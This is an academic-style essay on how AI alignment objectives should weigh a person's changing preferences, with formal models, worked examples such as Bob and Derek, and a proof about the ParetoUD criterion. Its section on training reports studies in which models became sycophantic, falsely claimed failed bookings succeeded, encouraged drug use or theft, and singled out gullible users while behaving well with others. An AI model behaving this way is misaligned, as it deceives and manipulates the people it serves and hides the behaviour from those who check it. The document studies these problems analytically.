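# Normative criteria for weighing changing human preferences in AI alignment

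## Preferences that change, and systems that change them

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. Most of its methods involve finding out what a person prefers and then building a system that delivers it. But preferences change, over minutes and over decades, and a system that talks to someone every day may be one of the causes. Its designers then have to decide whether it should serve the preferences the person had last year, has now, or will have after the system has influenced them.

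*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it holds Alice to a decision she no longer stands by, but if it complies, her first instruction was worthless, because she gave it for exactly this situation.

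In their second version of the story, which is worse, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she really is satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified. The assistant chose between two sets of wishes, one of which it had helped to produce.

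A *self* here means Alice in one state of mind, with the preferences she has in that state. The term does not imply that Alice is several persons.

### Four explanations for one changed request

Alice's second request could have quite different causes, and what the assistant ought to do depends on which of them is at work.

Alice may have new information, such as a call from her doctor saying that the alarming test results belonged to another patient. She still cares just as much about staying well, but she has revised her view of what fast food will do to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of change as easier to handle, along with changes that come from thinking harder. An assistant can at least try to serve what the person would want if she knew more.

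Alice may also just be hungry. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects psychological evidence that hunger and arousal reliably alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Time alone can have a similar effect. People often plan to wait for the better option while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate reward as the moment of choice approaches. This pattern fits Alice rather well. The old preference usually returns once the mood passes or the person eats, so it seems odd to say that her values changed and then changed back within a few hours.

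A third possibility is that there was never a settled preference behind either request. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines people's ratings of language model outputs. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In one dataset, the paper identifies 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. It classes 25 of these as answers with no real attitude behind them, 14 as judgements formed on the spot, four as measurement faults, and one as a genuine preference that had not yet firmed up. These cases were selected for their inconsistency, so the proportions can't be generalised to all ratings, but they do show that a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed mind. Not all of this instability is random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study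 of repeated moral choices by 404 people, links unstable answers to harder scenarios and longer deliberation.

Finally, Alice may have changed her values. She knows all the facts, she isn't hungry, and she gives the same answer every week: long dinners with friends now matter more to her than some extra years of life. Tan and colleagues call this genuine value change. It can come from slow drift, a transforming experience, or a decision, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it better. Some of it comes with age. In the research that Kanwal and Tran survey, adolescents give unusual weight to novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people increasingly prioritise emotional stability and close relationships. Genuine change is hard to weigh because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so no missing fact would settle which to follow.

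When a person makes two conflicting requests, an assistant sees only the requests, and existing methods for learning preferences do not separate possible causes such as hunger, a corrected belief or a genuine change in values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that hunger or a corrected belief should count as a change in what a person values, but they point out that filtering out such cases also takes judgement, for instance about which beliefs are correct. Better methods for diagnosing the cause might therefore reduce some of the trouble with changing preferences, though genuine changes would remain even if the diagnosis were perfect.

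### One reward function, but whose?

Developers usually train a language model on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare or rate the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score as high as possible on the predictions. The second model serves as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how good it is.

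Kanwal and Tran find that RLHF and related methods all assume that one objective can represent human preferences and that the authority of this objective never changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, likewise observe that established methods usually treat the target as fixed. This is harmless for many purposes. When a rater judges how well an answer followed instructions, it hardly matters that the rater will have other priorities in ten years. Tan and colleagues accept static preferences as a reasonable assumption for short interactions that do not depend much on their social setting. The assumption is harder to justify for an assistant that has a memory and serves the same person for years.

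AI systems can influence what people want and believe. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour creates new preferences. A recommender system that learns from clicks and then decides what to show next can therefore shift what its users like. Tomašev and colleagues summarise more direct evidence. In a randomised experiment, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about the people it addressed, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that last result, which is a reason not to treat all influence as damage. These experiments measured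 opinions and beliefs, however, and it is less clear how far AI systems change deeper values.

When a person's preferences change, the standard approach of maximising total reward over time does not specify whether to judge reward by the preferences Alice had at her first request or those she had at her second. By default, training uses whichever preferences she had when she supplied the ratings, even if nobody decided that those should count.

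### A model with more than one self

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, to make the choice visible. In the standard model, the AI system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A single reward function assigns a number to each step. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in every situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

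Their extension, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process or DR-MDP, lets the person change along with the world. It has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- $\Theta$ (theta) is the set of selves the person could become under some policy or other. Each $\theta$ covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions.
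- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next state and the next self, given the present state, the present self and the action. This is where the system's power over the person enters the model.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward function of the self $\theta$. There is one for every self.

Over $H$ steps, the worth of a policy $\pi$ by the lights of one self is

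$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_\theta(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \,\big|\, \pi\big],$$

the total reward that this self would expect if the system followed $\pi$.

The $\theta$ in this formula stays the same at every step, so each self rates the whole course of events, including periods when the person has different preferences. People do hold preferences of this kind. For example, a sober man can have firm views on what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.

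Carroll and colleagues object to treating the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world, covered by a single reward function, to avoid the extra machinery. This approach may mean that the person rates each step by the preferences they have at that step, which is a contestable choice made without argument. Otherwise, it leaves open who does the rating and gains nothing.

The model also needs a baseline. The *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, is the policy of never intervening. The *natural evolution* of a person's preferences is the way they would change under that policy. In symbols it is the probability distribution $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$, where $\xi^\theta$ stands for the sequence of selves the person passes through. *Influence* is any departure from natural evolution that the system causes, so a policy influences the person whenever

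$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The definition covers both good and bad influence, so it applies to a tutor as well as a manipulator. It also covers change that a system prevents. If Alice would have drifted back to preferring fast food within a month, an assistant that keeps her preferring salads is influencing her, even though her preferences don't change.

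Inaction is harder to identify in practice than to define. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the "do nothing" option, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their simplest example has one state of the world, two selves and two actions. At each step the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, "influenced Bob". If the system does nothing, he becomes "natural Bob" again or remains so. The two selves rate each step as follows.

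| | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even when he has become a believer, while Influenced Bob wants the system to always show it to him, even when he has stopped believing.

Suppose the system influences Bob in $k$ of $H$ steps. Natural Bob would value the total at $10(H-k) - 100k$, or $10H - 110k$, which is highest when $k$ is zero. Influenced Bob would value it at $-100(H-k) + 100k$, or $-100H + 200k$, which is highest when $k$ equals $H$. Over ten steps, never influencing him scores 100 with natural Bob and −1,000 with influenced Bob, while always influencing him scores −1,000 and 1,000. Influencing him in five of the ten steps scores −450 and 0, well short of the best result for either, and tossing a coin at every step gives the same scores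 on average.

So no policy is best for both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal according to every self the person could become. The two Bobs could assign different rewards without creating this ambiguity. If influenced Bob liked conspiracy theories more than natural Bob does, but still rated each step of inaction higher, doing nothing would be best for both. The example therefore depends on the values Carroll and colleagues chose, which they defend as plausible answers from a person asked in each state of mind.

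For every step the system switches from inaction to influence, natural Bob loses 110 and influenced Bob gains 200. Counting this as a net gain of 90 assumes that a point on one self's scale is worth a point on the other's, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. The model also takes every reward function as known, so the system's designers could understand both selves perfectly and still not know what to build.

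### Preferences about preferences

Most readers will want to side with natural Bob, partly because he would presumably object to being turned into influenced Bob. Such an objection is a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or how others may change them. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them. Alice's first request is easily read the same way, since she expected to crave fast food and wanted the craving not to count. She might also care about how she changes. For example, she might be glad to lose her worries through a doctor's explanation but resent an app that simply talked her out of them.

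Meta-preferences seem well suited to settling conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves, but they do not automatically take priority. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not override a strong ordinary preference, and a later self may also have different meta-preferences. A DR-MDP can express meta-preferences only indirectly, because its reward functions rate actions and states of the world and do not separately rate the change from one self to another. The same −100 from Natural Bob might mean that he detests the material or that he dreads how it would change him.

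A designer could, for example, pick one self and serve it, or accept only policies that every self rates at least as good as inaction. Kanwal and Tran think the second approach is so cautious that it reduces alignment to triviality. Each approach is an answer to the question of what rule an AI system should use to weigh the selves a person has been, is and could become, and how that rule should respond when the person's preferences change, sometimes because of the system.

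## Objectives that follow the preferences of one moment

The simplest way to choose among a person's selves is to pick one moment and go by the preferences the person has then. Carroll and colleagues compare several rules of this kind. Most add up rewards over $H$ steps, as in the standard model, and differ in which self rates each step. $H$, the number of steps a system plans for, is its *horizon*, and it matters almost as much as the choice of self. Below, $\theta_t$ is the person's self at step $t$, $\theta_0$ is the first self and $\theta_H$ is the last.

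### Rating each step as it happens

Under *real-time reward*, the self who lives through a step also rates it:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Judging each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment is appealing because only the person as they are then experiences it. A company that counts clicks measures roughly how well it satisfies those preferences.

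Suppose Bob starts out as natural Bob. If the system never shows him conspiracy theories, it earns $10H$, as before. If it shows him one at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, while he is still natural Bob, and gains 100 at each later step, because by then influenced Bob does the rating. The total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

Over one step, influence scores −100 and inaction scores 10. Over two steps, the scores are 0 and 20, and over three they are 100 and 30. After that, influence's lead grows by 90 with every step. Bob's objection counts only once, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

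A defender of real-time reward could accept this because, if the numbers are right, Bob gets more of what he wants. Carroll and colleagues answer that this defence assumes that the two Bobs' scales are comparable and that a person's good is a sum over moments, both of which are disputed. Natural Bob also can't protect himself by giving the influence a lower rating. For inaction to score higher over 100 steps, he would have to rate the first exposure below −8,900, and influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in response.

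Another of their examples seems to me more damaging than Bob's, because the two selves in it agree.

The first self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and the changed self rates them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step, so there is no normative ambiguity. But the changed self rates both options 20 points higher, so real-time reward favours influence at every step except the last. Over two steps, influence followed by inaction scores 25, while inaction at both steps scores 10. Someone who thinks only felt satisfaction matters might welcome this, but the system would no longer be following anybody's preferences.

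Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about long horizons. It covers finite models with two selves, in which every action has only one possible outcome, one particular action turns the first self into the second, and nothing can reverse the change. The result compares the best average reward per step that the system could earn by never changing the person, as the first self rates it, with an average it could earn after the change, as the second self rates it. If the second average is higher by some fixed margin, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person, because making the change loses a fixed amount of reward while the advantage keeps accumulating. The theorem does not cover Bob, who becomes natural Bob again when the system stops, but direct calculation gives the same pattern in his case.

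### The first self

One response is to ignore every later self and let the first one rate the whole course of events:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If changed preferences can't raise the score, the system should have no reason to change them. This works with natural Bob, whom the system leaves alone. But suppose the system first meets Bob when he already believes the conspiracy theories. His ratings favour constant exposure, so the system keeps exposing him, although he would return to his natural self if it stopped. This is *lock-in*, which means holding a person to preferences they would otherwise have left behind. If Bob recovered by chance, the system would convert him again over his objections. Asking him again periodically may not help, because influenced Bob would ask for more exposure.

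Carroll and colleagues give a less sinister example based on the cooking game *Overcooked*. A robot helps a player who can either put onions into pots or deliver finished dishes, and who comes to enjoy whichever task they do more often. The player starts out caring only about deliveries. A robot that serves these initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would help the team, because the player might come to enjoy it. Under real-time reward, the robot would instead steer the player towards onions, because each dish needs three onions but only one delivery, which gives a player who likes adding onions more to enjoy. It would do this by blocking the plates until the player gives up on deliveries and starts adding onions.

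Acting on a person's initial preferences can also lead them to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the Writer's Curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life. His initial preferences favour encouraging him and then keeping him writing indefinitely, even though he will rate each step −10 once he is a poet. The plan would be the same if he rated each step −10,000, because the rule gives his later misery no weight.

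Whether the assistant wrongs Derek is debatable. He wanted to write poetry even if it made him less happy, and people sometimes admire those who make that choice. But the example shows that a system serving only the first self can still have an incentive to influence someone.

### The last self

People often understand their lives better in retrospect, which is a reason to let the last self do the rating:

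$$U_{\text{FR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This objective is worse for Bob than real-time reward. Even with a single step, exposure produces an influenced Bob who looks back and rates it 100, whereas inaction leaves a natural Bob who rates inaction 10. Real-time reward counts natural Bob's −100 once, but this objective ignores any objection a person had beforehand, so a system can do anything to them as long as they end up approving.

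Derek's case produces an odd plan in which the assistant pushes him into poetry at every step except the last. The apparent reason is that once the encouragement ends, he becomes an ambitious non-poet again and looks back on all the poetry with satisfaction.

### The self the person would have become anyway

A less arbitrary choice might be to let the selves of the person's natural evolution do the rating, each weighted by its probability at that step:

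$$U_{\text{NS}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This *natural shifts* rule lets people grow, and the system can't gain by replacing the raters, because its actions don't affect who the raters are. Natural Bob doesn't change without the system's influence, so the system leaves him alone.

The rule works less well if Bob starts out influenced. He would recover after one step if left alone, so influenced Bob rates the first step and natural Bob rates the rest. The best plan is to expose him once more and then stop, for a total of $100 + 10(H-1)$. But a system that replans at every step never stops, because Bob is still influenced after each exposure. The system then computes a new baseline starting from influenced Bob, and the best plan is again to expose him once more before stopping.

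The natural evolution of preferences is also not always worth following. Derek would naturally stay ambitious and idle, so under the rule he still ends up in poetry. If a person's preferences would naturally get worse, say through a growing gambling habit, the system would probably serve the habit.

### Looking one step ahead

Since real-time reward went wrong with Bob only from the third step, a designer could forbid the system to plan at all. Under *myopic reward*, it picks whatever the present self rates highest right now:

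$$\max_{a_t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

Such a system leaves natural Bob alone, but it would keep feeding influenced Bob, so it does not avoid lock-in. Some harmful influence also raises reward immediately. In the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline earns a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but the reader becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and rates them lower afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait because the disillusionment comes later. With a longer horizon, real-time reward favours ordinary news until the last step, when lost trust can no longer reduce future ratings. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

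A longer horizon can expose the harms of one kind of influence while making another kind possible or worthwhile, so no length is safe in every case. In one constructed example, where the benefits of influence slowly fade, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender might always pick the video predicted to lead to the most watch time over the whole session, choosing one video at a time without planning a sequence. If its developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the sessions its choices produced and redeploy it, each round evaluates the current policy and then improves it, which is a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. With accurate enough predictions, the system ends up behaving as it would have with explicit long-term planning. Carroll and colleagues add that real recommenders have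 poor estimates, changing users and extra filters, and how much these weaken the effect is unknown.

### Forbidding influence altogether

The last rule keeps real-time reward but only allows policies that do not influence the person:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{RT}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A system could still book flights under this rule, as long as the booking doesn't change what the traveller wants. It could do little as a tutor or therapist, because that work is often meant to change the person. The six rules select the following plans in the three examples.

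| Rule | Bob, starting natural | Derek | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence him, from $H = 3$ | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| First self | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Last self | Influence him | Push him, then stop at the last step | News |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait, until he is disillusioned |
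| Real-time, no influence | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Only the objective in the bottom row avoids every plan that Carroll and colleagues find objectionable. It does so by selecting inaction each time, since they treat ordinary news as the default.

### Which rule does training follow?

Developers rarely choose one of these rules on purpose. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues tried to identify which rule each existing training method comes closest to. In their account, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Simpler recommenders, which pick the item with the best immediate prospects, correspond to myopic reward. Methods that learn what a person wants and then optimise it over a long interaction correspond to the first-self rule. The researchers' example is a therapy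 chatbot that learns what a client currently approves of, including some unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages those ways of thinking even though the client would have come to question them.

RLHF for language models can match either of two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is one token, RLHF resembles the last-self rule, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it, using whatever opinions they hold by then. Flattery and a confident tone are then ways to turn the rater into someone who approves. If a step is one whole reply, training is myopic because it considers only the next reply.

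Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches are loose. They assume, among other things, that the system can tell from the conversation which self it is dealing with. If it can't, the learned reward function mixes the preferences of many people in many moods. The raters are also often paid workers judging someone else's conversation, which gives the system an incentive to influence the worker and only indirectly the user. Training has also changed since 2024. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often add synthetic data generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central.

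### Does training on approval reward influence?

The best-understood effect is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Suppose that before training a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share $p$ of its answers. If training pushes only lightly towards higher reward, with strength $\beta$, their result implies that this share changes by approximately

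$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where the last two terms are the average learned rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them. Sycophancy therefore grows when raters' preferences have taught the reward model to score agreement higher on average. It hardly moves when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer anyway, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction. In their experiments such reward gaps were common, and they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

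Changing people goes further than agreeing with them, and the most direct test of it is an experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward such encouragement, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

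One of Williams and colleagues' settings resembles Bob's case. Simulated users who were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, asked the model for advice and then acted. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience in the simulation and gave higher ratings afterward, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. They concede that this setup is unrealistic. It shows that training can find such strategies when ratings reward them, but not how often real users' ratings reward them.

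Sharma and colleagues looked at real conversations with the assistant Claude, some of which users had chosen to rate. They flagged those that risked distorting a user's beliefs or value judgements, or in which the user handed over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, distorted belief, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among the rated conversations, the flagged ones got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, while users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it gave lower ratings. This is the weakness of the last-self rule in real data. Users approve of a conversation that has won them over and complain only if they notice the damage. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

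High approval from users also does not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones. The share of disempowering replies barely changed, so the reward model neither particularly favoured them nor filtered them out.

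*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026), a controlled study, gives some reason to doubt that users reward ever more flattery. In it, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, and about as many others used one for feedback on their emails. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one. The four versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. However, the accurate version made people more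 likely than the ordinary one did to lose confidence in their opinions. Training on ratings like these would push models towards leaving people's opinions undisturbed, which is closer to lock-in than to what happened to natural Bob.

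## Requiring every possible self to approve

Most of the rules in the last section let some of a person's selves do the rating and allow the others to lose without limit. Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule under which no self can lose. A policy passes only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Carroll and colleagues call this *unambiguous desirability*, or UD:

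$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

As before, $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that self $\theta$ expects from the whole course of policy $\pi$. UD is a *robustness criterion*, a rule that accepts a policy only if every self the person could become finds it acceptable.

Inaction always passes, because it is exactly as good as itself. To keep a system from settling for inaction when something better is available, Carroll and colleagues add a demand for Pareto efficiency. A policy $\pi$ that passes UD is efficient if there is no other policy $\pi'$ with

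$$EU_\theta(\pi') \ge EU_\theta(\pi) \text{ for every } \theta, \text{ and } EU_\theta(\pi') > EU_\theta(\pi) \text{ for at least one.}$$

*ParetoUD* accepts the policies that meet both conditions. Searching for $\pi'$ among all policies gives the same result as searching only among those that pass UD, because if every self likes $\pi'$ at least as much as $\pi$, and $\pi$ at least as much as inaction, then $\pi'$ passes UD too.

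Unlike a ban on influence, the rule can allow tutors and therapy chatbots, which are often meant to change people, if every self approves of the result. The rule also doesn't require comparing how strongly different selves prefer things, because each inequality uses only one self's ratings. If influenced Bob multiplied all his ratings by 1,000, the same policies would pass.

The idea has a precedent in game theory, where a deal is *individually rational* if no party would rather walk away from it. UD also generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. The analogy with a deal is imperfect because the parties to a deal exist before they sign it, while some of the selves whose approval UD requires will exist only if the system creates them.

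### Bob again

In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because by the earlier calculation $k$ influencing steps leave natural Bob $110k$ worse off than inaction would. Choosing the steps at random does not help, because his expected loss is then 110 times the expected number of influencing steps. Influenced Bob would gain $200k$, but under this criterion no gain to him, however large, can make up for natural Bob's loss.

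The verdict under UD is the same when the system first meets Bob as a believer, whereas the first-self rule kept him a believer. Natural Bob can still block the exposure because he is someone Bob could become, so the system stops the exposure and Bob recovers.

Influenced Bob objects strongly to this, rating ten steps of inaction at −1,000, the lowest score he gives any policy. His objection has no effect because UD lets a self block departures from inaction but not inaction itself. So the guarantee that no self is harmed means only that no self does worse than it would under inaction.

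### Is the rule trivial?

Kanwal and Tran argue that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD because it "leaves reward unchanged by construction", and that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations. They conclude that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers add some account of how to evaluate preference changes.

If their premise means that inaction keeps a person's preferences as they are, it conflicts with the model, in which preferences can evolve naturally under inaction. Bob, for example, stops believing in conspiracy theories, and someone else might grow up or take to gambling. A more charitable reading is that inaction changes nobody's total reward compared with inaction itself. That is true and proves that inaction passes UD in every model, but not that it passes ParetoUD, which also requires that no other policy dominate it.

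In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The system has one step, in which it can persuade Taylor to take up either career or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Stuck Taylor likes both careers equally, cook Taylor prefers cooking, and teacher Taylor prefers teaching. No policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous, but all three rate staying stuck as the worst outcome. Inaction therefore passes UD but fails ParetoUD, which requires the system to persuade Taylor one way or the other.

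One may still feel that Taylor should be left to work it out. That option cannot succeed in the model, which ends after one step with Taylor still undecided. With a longer horizon, Taylor might settle the matter alone, and the three selves could rate inaction quite differently.

So inaction does not always satisfy ParetoUD. It is harder to tell whether inaction is often the best policy under the rule. Carroll and colleagues tabulate the best policies under each of their objectives in five examples, which do not include Taylor's. Under ParetoUD, the baseline is best in four of them: Bob, Derek the reluctant poet, the news feed (counting ordinary news as the baseline) and a personal trainer. Under the rule that forbids influence, it is best in all five. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD is very conservative and that inaction may be the only policy to pass in many domains. But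 they built the examples to expose the faults of different objectives, so four out of five is not an estimate of how often ParetoUD would favor inaction in real use.

The exception hardly counts as a success for the rule. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and rates his situation −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. The original Charlie rates two units a day at 0, an improvement. The anxious Charlie rates two units at −5, but he would be even more disappointed with one.

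Frightening him therefore satisfies ParetoUD, and Charlie goes from rating his days −1 to rating them −5. His anxiety seems to lower all his ratings equally, so it cancels out when he compares two policies, and no self rates the change itself. Carroll and colleagues list this outcome as hard to assess. It seems bad to me, and it means that every self can approve of a policy while the person feels steadily worse.

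### When only inaction is left

For models with finitely many states, selves, actions and steps, there is an exact condition for when UD allows nothing better than inaction. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Kanwal and Tran give it. The derivation here is new to this discussion, though it relies on a standard fact about convex sets.

For each policy, list its gain over inaction by the lights of each self:

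$$g_\theta(\pi) = EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Inaction has a gain of zero for everyone. A policy passes UD if none of its gains is negative, and it is *better than inaction* if it passes and at least one gain is positive.

**UD allows nothing better than inaction if and only if there are weights $w_\theta > 0$, one for every self, for which inaction maximises $\sum_\theta w_\theta\, EU_\theta(\pi)$.**

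One direction has a short proof. Suppose such weights exist and some policy is better than inaction. None of the policy's gains is negative and at least one is positive, so their weighted total is positive because every self has a positive weight. The policy would then beat inaction under those weights, which contradicts the assumption.

For the other direction, suppose UD allows nothing better than inaction. A finite model has finitely many deterministic policies, and the system can achieve any weighted average of their gains by choosing among them at random. The achievable lists of gains therefore form a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, in a space with one dimension per self. Inaction is at the origin.

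Let $C$ be the set of all non-negative multiples of points in this shape. $C$ is convex, and it is closed because the shape has finitely many corners. It contains no point whose entries are all non-negative with at least one positive, since undoing the scaling would give a policy better than inaction.

Let $\Delta$ be the set of points whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. $C$ and $\Delta$ have no point in common, both are closed and convex, and $\Delta$ is bounded. The separation theorem for convex sets then supplies weights $w_\theta$ and a number $c$ such that

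$$\sum_\theta w_\theta x_\theta < c < \sum_\theta w_\theta y_\theta \quad \text{for all } x \in C,\ y \in \Delta.$$

The origin belongs to $C$, so $c$ is positive. No point of $C$ can have a positive weighted total, because multiplying the point by a large enough number would make the total exceed $c$. No policy therefore has a positive weighted total of gains, so inaction is optimal under these weights. For each self, $\Delta$ contains the point with a 1 for that self and a 0 for all the others, so the weight of each self is greater than $c$ and hence positive, which completes the proof.

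The restriction to finite models matters because, with infinitely many actions, the shape can be curved at the origin, and then the only weights that favour inaction may give some self a weight of zero.

The condition holds for Bob with any weights that count natural Bob's points at least 20/11 (about 1.8) times as heavily as influenced Bob's. With equal weights, influence is 90 points ahead at every step, but the condition requires only that one suitable set of weights exist. No such set exists for Taylor, because every self gains from either career and positive weights can't turn those gains into a loss.

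ParetoUD doesn't specify how to weigh one self's points against another's, but it still reduces to inaction whenever some weighting would make inaction the best policy overall. The more sharply the selves disagree, the easier it is to find such a weighting.

### Bargains and vetoes

The system can sometimes act even when the selves disagree about each action. Suppose there are two selves and inaction scores (0, 0). One action gives them (5, −1) and another gives them (−1, 5). Each action fails UD by itself because one self loses. If the system tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the expected gains are (2, 2), and both selves prefer that to inaction. Any probability of choosing the first action between 1/6 and 5/6 works. If the decision recurs, the system could instead alternate between the actions and get the same average gains.

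If the scores are instead (5, −6) and (−6, 5), tossing a coin gives (−0.5, −0.5), which is worse than inaction for both selves. The first self needs the first action to have a probability of at least 6/11, while the second can accept at most 5/11, so no mixture passes. With equal weights, each action totals −1 and inaction totals 0, as the condition requires. Each self would still rather have one of the actions than inaction, but either action harms one self more than it benefits the other.

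In a simpler special case of the condition, a single self prefers inaction to everything else the system could do. That self can veto any action, however much the other selves would gain. Natural Bob has this veto, and so does Derek's unhappy poet self, who will exist only if the assistant encourages Derek to write. The poet's veto rules out that encouragement, even though ambitious Derek wants it and is the only Derek who will exist if the assistant does nothing.

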